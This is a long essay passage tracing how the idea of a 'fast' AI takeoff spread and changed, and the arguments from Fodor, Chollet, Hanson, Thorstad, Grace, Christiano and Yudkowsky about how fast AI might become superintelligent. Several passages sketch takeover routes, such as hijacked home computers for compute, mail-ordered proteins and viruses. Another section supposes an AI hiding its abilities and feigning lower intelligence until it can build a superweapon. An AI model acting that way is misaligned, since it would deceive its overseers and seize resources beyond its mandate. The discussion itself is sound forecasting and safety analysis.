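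The essay exists in two versions. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, reposted one in which Alexander writes "I think we live in a different world", one where AI goes from below human level to above it very quickly. In the revised version, Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), he only asks what would follow if progress isn't slow and control isn't easy. Alexander had softened his claim, but the firmer wording stayed online under the name of a well-known organisation.

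Other people then treated the example as a definition. One forum commenter cites Alexander as describing hard takeoff as "a one-month thing", alongside Yudkowsky's "weeks or hours". The commenter argues that people who joined the conversation recently don't realise how fast a takeoff the early writers meant, and that a takeoff of a few years is far slower than what Yudkowsky was talking about. This is right about Yudkowsky in 2008, but less fair to the early writers as a group, since Bostrom's moderate category includes takeoffs lasting years.

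### The email about a hard takeoff

Alexander's essay soon reached people building AI. *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026), from the newsletter Internal Tech Emails, reprints an exchange from the court case between Musk and Altman. On 2 January 2016, about two weeks after the essay appeared, Demis Hassabis of the AI company DeepMind sent it to Musk to explain why open-sourcing AI might increase the danger. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, responded that "the article is concerned with a hard takeoff scenario" and set out the argument that if a hard takeoff occurs, and if safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, sharing everything would help someone unscrupulous build the unsafe kind.

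The opening words show that Sutskever was discussing someone else's scenario. Willison (2024) quoted the passage on a blog without them, starting at "If a hard takeoff occurs", so it reads as Sutskever's own line of thought. VentureBeat's *5 revealing details from OpenAI's emails with Elon Musk* went further and reported that Sutskever "was worried about a 'hard takeoff'". Perhaps he was, since he went on to argue that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. But in this email he only summarised the scenario, which depended on two conditions, and gave neither a probability nor a duration.

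In the main text of a public reply to Musk, OpenAI (2024) quoted Sutskever's conclusion about becoming less open but left out the paragraph on hard takeoff, the scenario that had prompted the discussion. VentureBeat included the scenario but presented it as a personal fear.

### Harris's week and Tegmark's Friday

In his TED talk *Can we build AI without losing control over it?*, the neuroscientist and author Sam Harris asked the audience to imagine an AI no smarter than a team of researchers at Stanford or MIT. Electronic circuits work about a million times faster than biochemical ones, he said, so the machine should think a million times faster and do 20,000 years of human-level intellectual work in a week.

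The arithmetic is correct, and at the same rate an eight-hour night would contain about 900 years of thinking. But Harris's week measures how much work a fast machine does, not how long it takes to become superintelligent, and it leaves out any waiting for experiments or new hardware. Fast circuits also don't guarantee fast thought, because a single thought may take a great many steps. Harris kept the point about human response, asking how people could understand or constrain a mind that worked at this pace. He said that the rate of progress toward such a machine "doesn't matter", because any continuing progress would eventually get there.

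The physicist Max Tegmark gives the fullest timetable in his story *The Last Invention of Man*, published in Nautilus. A secret team launches an AI called Prometheus at nine on a Friday morning. It is slightly worse than its makers at programming AI systems but vastly faster. By ten it has redesigned itself once and is still below human level. At two in the afternoon the team starts up the fifth version, which far exceeds their performance benchmarks. By nightfall the team has put Prometheus to work earning money online.

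This is close to the overnight version, but Tegmark keeps much of what other retellings left out. The team deliberately trains Prometheus to be extraordinary at AI programming because they accept Good's argument, which Tegmark quotes with its proviso about docility. They also keep the machine off the internet because they fear its goals will change as it improves.

The improvement is also uneven. On Sunday morning Prometheus still has rather narrow abilities and is bad at making films, but it learns by watching a few hundred of them. The team's media company takes a month to reach daily revenue of $10 million and three months to pass $100 million. New technology takes longer still, because human engineers have to understand and build what Prometheus designs. One could therefore say that this takeoff lasts five hours, a weekend or several months, depending on whether it ends with superhuman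 AI programming, a broad range of skills or power over the economy.

The story also loses some of its context when it appears on its own. The chapter on the intelligence explosion in *Life 3.0* (Tegmark, 2017) includes sections called "Slow Takeoff and Multipolar Scenarios" and "What Will Actually Happen?" Someone who read only the magazine story would have seen one timetable without the alternatives.

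### From hours to years

While these stories circulated, other writers stretched "fast" to cover longer periods. The LessWrong forum's wiki defines a hard takeoff as one that happens "in a matter of minutes, days, or months", and a soft one as lasting years or decades. Six months is about 260,000 times as long as one minute, so two people could accept this definition and still expect takeoffs that call for very different responses. The wiki also counts a takeoff lasting months as hard, though Bostrom had called it moderate. A textbook from the French AI safety centre CeSIA instead defines a slow takeoff as one lasting "months or years", so an eight-month takeoff is slow by its definition but hard by the wiki's.

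Alexander's usage changed too. In his 2023 Astral Codex Ten post *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, he distinguished slow and fast takeoffs by the shape of the curve of AI progress. In a slow takeoff, AI gradually speeds up AI research. In a fast one, a single key insight might take AI from far below human level to human level or beyond. This definition doesn't specify a number of days. In another Astral Codex Ten post, he still linked takeoff speed to warning, writing that if a fast takeoff came, conventional wisdom would still put transformative AI thirty years away.

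By then a year had become a common figure. *II. From AGI to Superintelligence*, from Situational Awareness by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, describes an intelligence explosion in which automated researchers achieve a decade of algorithmic progress in a year or less. In 2025 Alexander and the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo discussed the *AI 2027* scenario in *2027 Intelligence Explosion*, an episode that the Dwarkesh Podcast billed as a "month-by-month model". An abstract of Alexander (2025), *My takeaways from AI 2027*, applies "fast takeoff" to a transition that might take a year. The 2015 example took a month, but it covered a different stretch, from the level of a cow to engineering around the sun.

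The blogger daveshap, in *AI Slow vs. Fast Takeoff, Defined*, stretched the term further. He says it originally meant a change over "potentially days or even hours", and claims that nobody with technical education or hands-on experience thinks this remotely feasible. He overstates this, since Yudkowsky, an AI researcher, had argued for such speeds at length. Daveshap himself believes in a "fast takeoff" over about three years. Extrapolating METR's measurements, he projects that AI will succeed half the time on 850-hour tasks by mid-2027 and, a year later, on tasks of nearly 60,000 hours, or about thirty years of full-time work. Before he looked into the term's history, he would have defined it as unabated exponential progress. That definition has no start or end, so it describes a rate of growth rather than a transition. He concludes that a term covering both meanings is useless.

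Altman's remarks are a less clear example than they first appear. *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence could be just 'a few thousand days'* (Morris, 2024) reports his prediction and calculates that 2,000 days is five and a half years and 5,000 nearly fourteen. But Altman was counting from 2024, not from the first human-level AI, so he was estimating when superintelligence might arrive rather than how long a takeoff would last. In 2026 he spoke of a faster takeoff than he had expected, and VibeCodeHQ's *Sam Altman* quotes him concluding that superintelligence is "not that far off". The progress he described there, from middling school mathematics to new research, had taken about a year. He gave no length for the takeoff, and he used "fast" to mean something close to "soon".

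The concern about whether people could respond in time remained after this change in timescale, since it doesn't depend on an overnight takeoff. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that society would have to settle questions such as the rights of digital beings far faster than its institutions were designed to work, with little time for trial and error.

### How far the short version travelled

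Urban's essay reached people outside the field. Guan (2015), in *Wait But Why*, recommended it on the Future of Life Institute's website as "a perfect primer for the layperson". Another enthusiast made a much shorter version, explaining in Product Hunt's *AI Revolution* that the original had 23,532 words and took an hour and thirty-two minutes to read. One online copy of Harris's talk has just over five million views.

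These audience figures don't show how many people came to expect an overnight takeoff, or which retelling persuaded them. The influence of films is also uncertain. Daveshap thinks *The Terminator* and its fictional AI, Skynet, clearly inspired the original idea, but he offers no evidence, and Good's 1965 paper on the intelligence explosion appeared 19 years before the film.

The scene in which researchers go home and return to a superintelligence is harder to trace than the short durations. It isn't in Urban's scenario or Alexander's example, and Tegmark's team stays in the building all weekend. It may come partly from how AI progress looks to outsiders. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten imagined engineers improving an AI step by step inside a company, with a result that "could hit like an earthquake overnight" for the public. Without the part about the engineers, that remark would describe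 an overnight takeoff, but there is no direct evidence that the popular version arose this way.

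## The case against self-improvement within hours or days, and the replies

Critics objected to very short takeoffs long before the popular stories appeared. In *Re: Singularity*, a 1998 exchange on a futurist mailing list, one participant argued that history contains sharp changes in growth rates but not in levels. If an economy's growth rate jumps from 1% to 10% a year, the change is dramatic, but the economy is almost exactly the same size the next morning. They thought history gave some support to faster growth, but very little to "AI gods in a few weeks". Defenders of a fast takeoff replied that the feedback in a self-improving AI makes it unlike anything in history.

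Later critics have given more specific reasons for doubt. Some of these would rule out a takeoff within hours but not within months, while others would rule out an intelligence explosion at any speed.

### Research takes time

In *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2*, James Fodor calls it "simply absurd" that AI research could go from clearly below human level to clearly above it in hours or days. He argues that scientific and engineering projects don't progress that fast and that history has no precedent for it. Until AI reaches human level, he says, the research can only be done by minds of human ability or less. He grants that a simulated human brain might run much faster than a real one, but notes that Bostrom expects other forms of machine intelligence to come first.

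Fodor also thinks that Bostrom's arguments assume the speed they are meant to establish. Bostrom suggests that the gap between a very dull person and Einstein may be small on the full scale of possible intelligence. Fodor replies that this doesn't show how long the gap takes to cross. A commenter reasonably answered that distance and time are probably somewhat related, so Bostrom's point is still weak evidence. The Bayesian Investor blog's 2014 *Book review* of *Superintelligence* had made a similar complaint, that Bostrom gave an implausibly high probability to a takeoff within days, with little thought for how quickly intelligence evolved or software usually improves.

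The main weakness of Fodor's argument is its starting point. Vinge and Yudkowsky both start timing once an AI can drive the research itself, when the pace of research no longer depends on the speed of human scientists. Another commenter added that AI had recently gone from below to above human level at several narrow tasks quite quickly, but admitted that such comparisons depend heavily on which cases one picks.

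But a superhuman researcher would still have to wait for some things. Fodor argues that new technology requires experiments and prototypes, and that computers can't simulate most of the physical systems involved well enough to replace these tests. The AI's own design would need trial and error too, because its many parts have to work together without one slowing down the rest.

A few slow steps can set the speed of a whole process. One example is the first nuclear reactor, which Yudkowsky uses to make a different point, about returns on self-improvement. When Enrico Fermi's team started it up in Chicago in 1942, each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones, and the neutron level doubled every two minutes. About 0.6% of the neutrons came out after a delay. If they had all come out promptly, the same average would have doubled the level every tenth of a second, 1,200 times as fast. Similarly,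 if an AI did 99% of its research instantly but the other 1% took three days, each round of improvement would still take three days.

Fodor adds that an AI couldn't defeat governments without factories, energy, raw materials and probably human staff, which would take years or decades to put in place. A commenter disagreed, citing Yudkowsky's scenario in which an AI orders proteins by mail and uses them to build nanotechnology. The commenter suggested that if these machines doubled in number every 100 seconds, they could extract uranium from the sea and make a million nuclear missiles in about two hours.

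Another commenter then looked up how much uranium the sea contains. A litre of seawater holds about 3 micrograms, and only 0.72% of that is the isotope needed for a bomb. On those figures, one bomb would take about two cubic kilometres of seawater, and a million would take about half the Mediterranean. (The commenter's total was ten times higher, apparently because of an arithmetic error.) The defender of the scenario conceded the point about uranium and proposed lethal viruses instead. This was a better answer, since making a virus doesn't take large quantities of any material, but it concerns the harm a superintelligent AI could do, not how quickly an AI could become superintelligent.

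If Fodor is right about experiments, a takeoff within hours is practically impossible. His argument is much weaker against a takeoff lasting a year, which is long enough for more than a hundred three-day experiments in a row. The need for factories could keep an AI from becoming powerful for longer, but the AI might become far more intelligent than people well before then.

### Intelligence depends on its surroundings

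François Chollet, who created Keras, a widely used tool for building neural networks, argued in a 2017 essay that an intelligence explosion is impossible. Yudkowsky replied point by point in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he founded.

Chollet's main argument is that intelligence depends on a body and a culture as well as a brain. A human brain in an octopus's body might not survive for more than a few days, and children who grow up outside human culture don't develop human intelligence. If the brain mattered most, he argues, people with exceptionally high IQs would have exceptional power over the world, and they don't. He concludes that improving an AI's "brain" without changing its surroundings would achieve little, just as speeding up the conveyor belt alone doesn't raise a factory's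 output. In his view, civilisation as a whole will create superhuman AI, and that AI will be no more able than an individual person to build something greater than itself.

Yudkowsky accepts that any mind needs some experience to learn from, but denies that it must need a lot. An AI might learn to control an octopus's body in three days instead of three decades. His main example is AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, without studying any human games. In three days, it surpassed everything people had learned about Go over many centuries.

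He also denies that the limits of human geniuses reveal much about machines. Einstein's brain had the same basic design as other people's, and it wasn't a hundred times larger or ten thousand times faster. Similarly, the fact that the cleverest chimpanzees don't build rockets doesn't show that people can't reach the Moon. A large group also doesn't always outperform one mind. Garry Kasparov, then the best chess player in the world, won a game against thousands of people who coordinated their moves online under the guidance of four chess masters.

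AlphaGo Zero is a good counterexample to the idea that no single system can outdo what a whole culture has learned, but it is weaker evidence about how fast research can go. Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, so the program could practise without waiting for anything outside the computer. The three days also cover only the program's learning. People had to design it first, and it came nearly two years after the original AlphaGo.

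Chollet also appeals to the "no free lunch" theorem, which says that no problem-solving method beats chance when averaged over all possible problems. Yudkowsky answers that most possible problems have no pattern, whereas the real world has many patterns. Suppose a coin of unknown bias has landed heads 150 times and tails 75 times. A simple statistical rule puts the chance of heads next time at about two-thirds, and it works for a coin with any other bias. A person is more general still, and can also notice when heads and tails alternate. The theorem therefore doesn't prevent one mind from being better than another at nearly everything that matters in practice.

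Chollet also argues that self-improving systems are already common and don't explode. Science produces tools for better science, and money earns more money, but bottlenecks and opposing forces keep progress roughly linear. Yudkowsky replies that the world economy has grown exponentially despite many bottlenecks. This refutes the claim that such systems can't grow exponentially, but the economy takes about fifteen years to double, so it is no evidence for growth within hours.

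Chollet had written that human brains were never a significant bottleneck in designing AI. In reply, Yudkowsky imagines AI researchers who think a thousand times faster but still run their experiments on ordinary computers. He guesses that progress might speed up by a factor of only 50, because they would spend so much time waiting for results. At that rate, they would make a year of progress in about a week, and about 17 days of progress in an eight-hour night. Even that wouldn't produce a superintelligence by morning unless they were already very close to building one.

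Chollet argues that an intelligence explosion can't happen over any period, because an AI would never improve much faster than the civilisation around it. This argument fails because the same reasoning would have shown that humans could never far surpass chimpanzees. The weaker claim that an AI needs time to learn from the world and test its ideas there still stands. That makes an overnight takeoff less likely, but it is hard to see why it would prevent one that takes months.

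### Thousands of small insights

Robin Hanson objects less to rapid growth than to the idea that it would all happen within one small project. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects his and Yudkowsky's blog posts from 2008, beginning with Hanson's imaginary company UberTool. The company plans to use its tools to improve its tools, keep the best improvements to itself, and emerge only when it can dominate most industries. Hanson asks what it would take to convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of success.

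He then describes the engineer Douglas Engelbart, who came close to trying it. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help improve one another. By 1968 his team could demonstrate the mouse, video conferencing, email and hypertext, when most computer professionals had never seen any of them. Engelbart had understood the most powerful invention of his century earlier than almost anyone, and his skilled team was using its own tools to make better ones. But he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team dispersed.

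Hanson doubts that Engelbart would have done much better even if he had travelled through time to see modern software. He argues that an effective tool needs "thousands of small insights" from a large community of people who build and use such tools, as well as a few key insights. He later applied the same argument to Bostrom's book. Hanson thinks "intelligence" is just a name for being good at a great many mental tasks, so there is no one place to improve it. He compares expecting a single project to invent superintelligence to expecting a medieval blacksmith to forge "industry" alone in his workshop.

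The project would also have to innovate faster than the rest of the world combined. If better software makes it easier to write better software, competitors benefit too. The project could prevent this by keeping its discoveries secret, but it would then give up the income from selling them. In *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011*, Hanson judged it quite unlikely that one AI team could find an innovation that took it "from tiny to taking over the world within a few weeks". Muehlhauser (2016), in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*, calls him one of the best-informed critics of a "local" explosion, meaning one inside a single project.

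Yudkowsky thinks Engelbart failed because his loop was incomplete, since his tools helped his researchers work but didn't change their brains. Evolution similarly produces better animals but rarely improves evolution itself. An AI that could rewrite its own way of thinking would have no such fixed part. It might also use its resources better than a group could. Four chimpanzees together can't do what one human can, and a thousand scientists who have each read part of a field may not match one mind that has read all of it, even if they talk to one another.

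Hanson tried to test this theory against history. He reasoned that if changes to the process of innovation matter most, writing and science should have caused the great accelerations in human growth. But he thought it implausible that writing caused farming, since few people could write and what they wrote didn't help farmers much. He attributed the industrial revolution mainly to networks of specialists, because scientific thinking had appeared in many earlier societies without having much effect. He added that an AI that could redesign itself might not have the wisdom to do it well.

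Yudkowsky thought Hanson was reading too much into his posts and gave a more complicated history, in which farming eventually led to cities and cities to writing. Hanson then reasonably asked why anyone should expect this kind of change to cause a future speed-up if it hadn't caused the past ones. Yudkowsky can answer that an AI able to rewrite itself would be unlike anything before it, but then history can't provide much evidence for his view either.

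*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a post on Astral Codex Ten, suggests that Hanson's position is probably less relevant than it was in 2008, because machine learning has advanced much faster than brain uploading, which Hanson had expected to come first. This counts against his wider forecast but not against the argument about small insights, which applies to any kind of software.

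If that argument is correct, no small project will overtake the world within weeks, let alone overnight. The world as a whole could still change extremely fast. Hanson thought the economy might come to double every month, which would mean growing about 4,000-fold in a year.

### Good ideas become harder to find

The philosopher David Thorstad makes the most general objection in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). He accepts for the sake of argument that AI may reach roughly human intelligence, but doubts that its intelligence would then keep growing at an accelerating rate until it was hundreds or thousands of times greater than ours. Even steady exponential growth may be too slow for this. If intelligence doubled every two years, a thousandfold increase would take twenty years.

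Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond. The first fish are easy to catch, but the rest are warier and live deeper, so each catch takes longer than the last. In the 1950s, American regulators approved more than forty new drugs for every billion dollars spent on research, after adjusting for inflation. By the 2000s they approved fewer than one. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years between 1971 and 2014, but each researcher's work came to achieve one-eighteenth as much, and the industry kept up the pace only by greatly increasing its spending. Thorstad expects AI researchers to face the same trouble, because the problems themselves get harder no matter who works on them.

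Bottlenecks would slow the process further. If a task takes ten hours and an AI does nine hours of it instantly, the task still takes an hour, however clever the AI is. Thorstad thinks people may well learn to mine materials, build factories and generate power faster, but he doesn't think every one of these processes will become thousands of times more efficient overnight.

He also argues that intelligence rises much more slowly than the computing power behind it. The number of transistors in the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go, weather forecasting and protein structure prediction, exponential increases in computing power have produced only linear gains in performance.

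This last argument depends on the choice of scale. Chess and Go players use Elo ratings, on which every 400-point gain multiplies a player's odds of beating a given opponent by ten. Linear growth in Elo is therefore exponential growth in the odds of winning. Thorstad is right that believers in an explosion should say what they are measuring, but so should critics who say progress has been linear.

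Thorstad is more convincing on Bostrom's equation, in which the rate of improvement is effort divided by recalcitrance. To get an explosion, Bostrom supposes that an AI's effort rises in proportion to its intelligence and that recalcitrance falls in proportion, so the rate of improvement rises with the square of intelligence. As evidence that recalcitrance might fall this way, he suggests that systems had been doubling in capacity every 18 months with roughly constant effort. Thorstad replies that the effort behind better chips wasn't constant, and that a doubling in hardware isn't a doubling in intelligence. Once these assumptions are corrected, the equation no longer produces an explosion.

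In Bostrom's version of the model, according to Thorstad, intelligence doubles after 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its original level after 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. The takeoff therefore takes 18 months from human level, but someone who first noticed the AI when it was already a thousand times more intelligent would see the rest happen in about three days.

Yudkowsky's main evidence against diminishing returns is that human evolution doesn't seem to have slowed down. MIRI adds an argument from brain size. A large brain uses a lot of energy, so evolution favours a larger one only when the benefit of the extra tissue outweighs the energy it needs. Our ancestors' brains kept growing for millions of years, which suggests to Yudkowsky that extra tissue was becoming more valuable, probably because the brain was getting better at using it.

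The comparison has limits, and Yudkowsky acknowledges some of them. In *New report*, his summary of the 2013 paper, he says that the evolutionary pressure for intelligence was probably increasing over this period. If returns were diminishing somewhat, rising pressure could still produce steady progress. He also says that what is hard for evolution is almost certainly different from what is hard for human engineers or for an AI. The evidence also stops at human level, while Thorstad is mainly concerned with what happens far beyond it. Since these changes took millions of years, they can't show that any of them could happen overnight.

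In what may be a stronger reply, a critic of Thorstad's paper points out that standard models of economic growth already include diminishing returns, yet still predict accelerating growth if AI can do most human work and a growing economy keeps adding AI workers. Suppose each doubling of AI capability requires one and a half times as much research as the one before. With a fixed number of researchers, progress slows. But if each doubling also doubles the amount of research AI can do in a given time, each one takes three-quarters as long as the one before. If the first takes a year, ten doublings take a little under four years, and the tenth takes about four weeks. If each doubling instead requires three times as much research as the one before, every doubling takes longer than the last and no explosion occurs.

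A defender of the paper answered that Thorstad never called diminishing returns a decisive obstacle. They were one of five reasons for scepticism, which together put the burden of proof on anyone who expects an explosion. The critic's models meet part of that burden, but only if AI can replace people in most of the work, including the slow parts, because otherwise Thorstad's bottlenecks would still limit progress.

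Thorstad's argument, if it holds, would rule out a prolonged explosion at any speed, including the takeoffs of months or years that Bostrom called moderate. It is weaker against a short burst. Thorstad allows that early improvements to a new technology can come quickly, and that diminishing returns may not seriously hinder research that goes only a little beyond present knowledge.

### Gains that developers have already used

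Bostrom argued that an AI's abilities could jump suddenly, partly because it could draw on spare hardware and data it had not yet read. Katja Grace, a researcher who led the online reading group on his book, thought that developers would probably have used these resources already. More hardware and data also help an AI that is still below human level, so a team has good reason to use them before it reaches that level. The gains are also one-off, since an AI that has already read the internet can't get the same benefit by reading it again.

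Fodor made the same point about hardware, writing that a promising project would hardly spend years on primitive machines and move to powerful ones only when the AI was nearly finished. Much as Grace expected, developers of language models have since trained their systems on a large part of the internet's text from the beginning.

The share of obtainable hardware that an AI's developers already use could make a large difference to how fast it improves. In Yudkowsky's 2008 example, 10,000 times as much computing power cut the time needed for planned changes from fifty years to five. If the developers were already using 1% of the hardware the AI could obtain, its computing power could increase only a hundredfold. With the same relationship between speed and computing power, the AI would become about three times faster, and the planned changes would take about sixteen years.

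Other members of the reading group tried to defend the idea of a jump. One suggested that an AI below a certain level might be unable to read, so the internet would suddenly become useful to it once it passed that level. But the same person admitted that someone would then have to explain why the ability to read appeared so suddenly. Another possibility was that a human-level AI could earn or steal the money for more computers. That would help a few people in a basement more than a government project that already had all the computers it wanted.

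A third reply was that computers already exceed people in speed and memory. If quality of thinking were the last area in which an AI caught up with people, the AI would be superhuman overall as soon as it did. This is a good reason to doubt that AI will stay at exactly human level for long. It doesn't show how long that last gain in quality would take, or how quickly the AI would improve afterward.

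An AI could probably take over new hardware quickly. In a separate LessWrong discussion, one commenter estimated that about 52,000 hijacked home computers could match the 35,000 processor cores used to render the film *Avatar*, even if the AI used only half of each machine's capacity. Criminals were renting out networks that could be combined to reach that size for about $2,500 a month. Separate computers can each render part of a film, but Fodor warns that an AI's calculations may be much harder to divide, and that finding an efficient way to do it could take a long time.

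Grace agreed with Bostrom that a promising project would attract people and money, but observed that this often happens without any project coming to rival the rest of the world. She asked roughly how much the effort would grow and how much an AI would need before it became the main source of its own improvement. She thought the chapter hadn't given enough reason to expect a fast takeoff, though she didn't say one was impossible. The case for a jump within hours relies heavily on a stock of unused resources, but a feedback loop that builds up over months or years doesn't need one.

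### Which takeoffs the objections exclude

Much of the disagreement depends on the duration people have in mind. In the same LessWrong discussion, one commenter thought Yudkowsky's "weeks or hours" sounded "crankish" but didn't object to the idea that human-level AI might become superhuman within two years. Another also found two years plausible, since developers who had finally discovered the right method could apply it on a larger scale, but called this "quite a different thing from a hard takeoff". Many people now would call a two-year takeoff fast.

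Fodor's point about experiments and Grace's about unused resources count mostly against takeoffs of hours or days. They are weak objections to Forethought's view, for example, that AI will compress decades of scientific and technological progress into years or months. Hanson's argument also counts against takeoffs of weeks, and perhaps months if useful insights must come from the whole economy, but it applies only to one project leaving everyone else behind, not to several large companies advancing together.

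Only Chollet's and Thorstad's arguments would also rule out an explosion lasting years. Chollet's is too strong to be believable, and Thorstad's is mainly about how far AI can improve before progress slows. An AI that became thirty times more capable in eight months and then hardly improved for a decade would fit Thorstad's expectations quite well, but people would still have had only those eight months to deal with it.

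## The gradualist view that takeoff takes years

Paul Christiano wrote in 2018 that the main disagreement about takeoff is over what happens before superintelligence, not after it. He argued that before anyone builds incredibly powerful AI, someone will build AI that is "merely very powerful". The weaker kind might make the world economy grow by 50% a year and the stronger kind by 100%. He thought the weaker kind would probably arrive years before the stronger, not months or decades. The strongest systems would therefore arrive in a world that AI had already changed a great deal and where most people were alarmed.

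Christiano's reason is that a worse version of something is usually easier to build, and a worse version of something hugely valuable is still worth having. If a company can raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier someone could have raised half as much to train one that would transform the world but couldn't take it over, and made enormous profits for six months. He thought this pattern had held for most technologies, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception.

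He also proposed calling takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, while doubling in one year requires 100%. The world economy has recently grown by 3 or 4% a year, so even a slow takeoff would involve growth about five times as fast as today's.

Suppose output grows by 10%, 15%, 25% and 40% in four successive years and then doubles in the fifth. It rises 2.2-fold over the first four years, so the takeoff is slow. If output instead grows by 3% a year for three years, by 30% in the fourth, and then doubles in the fifth, it rises only 1.4-fold over the first four years, so the takeoff is fast.

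AI Impacts, a research group, looked for historical precedents for a fast takeoff in this sense, meaning a doubling with no earlier doubling over a period four times as long. It found two, around the time people took up farming. Christiano doubted the numbers, which come mostly from estimates of ancient populations.

The test doesn't limit how quickly the last stage can happen. If output doubled between 2031 and 2035, and an AI then went from human level to superintelligence in one night, the takeoff would still count as slow. Christiano therefore needed a separate argument against an overnight jump.

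### The argument against a one-day takeoff

In a September 2021 online exchange with Yudkowsky about their disagreements, Christiano argued that if an AI could run through the whole explosion in a day, a system built years earlier could have done it in a month, so the explosion would have happened then. He also expected AI to overtake human researchers when it was about as fast as they are, at which point its abilities would take perhaps a year to double. He saw no reason why it should overtake them only once its abilities could double in ten seconds.

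He expected the doublings to get shorter from there, perhaps from twelve months to six and then three. If each took half as long as the one before, the whole series would take two years, and the eighth doubling would take about three days. His view therefore allows for very fast growth at the end, but only after a long and obvious buildup.

This is a good argument against the overnight version, but it assumes that people use the earlier systems. Christiano said a hard takeoff would be very likely if people were unwilling or unable to use AI to speed up AI research, for reasons unrelated to its abilities, and then one day became willing. The argument also assumes that many developers are already working on AI. He thought AlphaGo had improved so suddenly because a large laboratory had taken on a problem that individual programmers had been working on. With AGI, he expected the industry to have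 invested trillions of dollars and found the easy gains before anyone could build it.

Yudkowsky thought that even a rich industry can overlook the method that matters. The Wright brothers' success didn't depend on the world pouring money into flight, and he expected the decisive AI to be a strange prototype outside the main area of investment. He also returned to the nuclear chain reaction, in which a tiny rise in the multiplication factor, from 0.999 to 1.001, turns a reaction that dies out into one that grows exponentially.

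In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Alexander found this comparison confusing. Codex, an early coding assistant, had probably made AI research a little easier, but superintelligence did not follow within days. Yudkowsky therefore has to assume that AI helps a little, then stops helping more as it improves, and then suddenly does everything. Alexander thought such a specific prediction needed more evidence than Yudkowsky had given.

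Christiano thought the best argument for Yudkowsky's side was the comparison between chimpanzees and humans, where small changes to the brain had enormous effects. He replied that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for their ability to do science, so easy improvements went unused, whereas AI companies will be trying hard to make their systems useful. Alexander compared evolution to a company that makes brilliant products for years without a sales department, then opens one and sells millions of units overnight, an easy gain that few real companies would miss for long.

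Yudkowsky answered that, whatever evolution was selecting for, the example shows that a modest addition to a chimpanzee-like brain can produce a general thinker. That is true, so a jump is possible, but the example doesn't show that AI developers will come across one. Alexander concluded that the analogy is weak evidence.

### What each expected to see first

Christiano expected AI to become useful in small steps. He thought coding assistants would start out bad, get slightly less bad, and greatly speed up programming long before any catastrophe. The growth in AI's share of Anthropic's code fits this well. It is only weak evidence against Yudkowsky's view, because he had said he would have no right to be very surprised if such tools stagnated for five years or made a massive leap in two.

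Yudkowsky expected the world economy to stay on its usual trend until AI killed everyone "in 3 seconds". If AGI hadn't arrived within ten years, he thought there might be self-driving cars, much better coding tools and a hundred-billion-dollar industry in AI companions. But he struggled to name anything that would support his view before the catastrophe. Christiano objected that people shouldn't claim credit for predicting events unless they said in advance what to expect. This is a fair complaint, though Yudkowsky's view could still be true even if it is hard to test.

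Yudkowsky and Christiano also disagreed about whether economic output would reveal a dangerous AI in time. Yudkowsky said that researchers could already design a vaccine in a day, and that most of the delay came from getting permission to sell it. An AI that designed one in an hour would therefore add almost nothing to output. He added that a company whose AI was about to kill everyone might also have the technology for a true self-driving car, but regulators would still be a few years from approving it. Christiano replied that AI could improve factories, robots, solar panels and computer chips, and that at least one country would probably build them.

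A capable AI might also hide its abilities. Yudkowsky argued that an AI that could conceal 95% of what its actions meant would do nothing suspicious until it could conceal everything. In Alexander's illustration, an AI has an IQ of 200 that doubles every six months and needs an IQ of 800 to build a superweapon. Its best strategy is to pretend to be less intelligent and wait a year. During that year, output would grow more slowly than the AI's real abilities, so economists would see little sign of danger.

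Yudkowsky also thought passing the test might not matter. He imagined a scenario in which crude AI persuades voters in several countries to open their borders and allow more housing, which doubles world output over four years, but someone then builds AGI and everyone still dies.

According to Alexander, Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance. Fast here means failing the output test, and a takeoff could fail it and still last a year or more. In a comment, Christiano gave about 30% for a fast takeoff in this sense and perhaps 10 to 20% for the "crazier world" Yudkowsky imagined. Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus were close to Christiano, giving a 69% chance that the four-year doubling would come first, though their estimate had fallen about four points after the debate.

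### Why "slow takeoff" misleads

Christiano wrote that a slow takeoff means AI has a larger impact on the world, *sooner*. This makes sense if superintelligence arrives on the same date either way. If that date is 2040, a slow takeoff might transform the economy by 2035, while a sudden one would leave it much the same until 2040.

Yudkowsky called this framing disingenuous, because people who expect a gradual takeoff usually also expect superintelligence later. If they expect superintelligence in 2060 and a large impact by 2050, that impact comes ten years after the sudden takeoff in the example. So whether "slow" means sooner depends on whether one counts forward from today or backward from superintelligence.

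Raymond Arnold's LessWrong post *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* argues that a smooth takeoff may be the quicker kind, and warns of the effect of the term "slow takeoff" on policymakers. Arnold had long assumed that a slow takeoff was one that took longer. He suspects the confusion arose because Christiano, who popularised the term, happened to expect both a smooth takeoff and a late one.

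Arnold proposed "smooth" and "sharp" instead, or the older "soft" and "hard". He would also have accepted "continuous" and "discontinuous" but thought they had too many syllables for people to keep using them. One commenter agreed that the old term caused confusion, but had always taken "fast" to describe the steepness of the curve, which isn't what Arnold meant by it, so new labels would help only if people also said what they were measuring.

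Tom Davidson, who built an economic model of takeoff, also considers "slow" a misnomer. Alexander explained why on Astral Codex Ten by comparing AI progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is steep even though each point on it is only slightly higher than the one a millimetre away.

### Why GDP may give the wrong date

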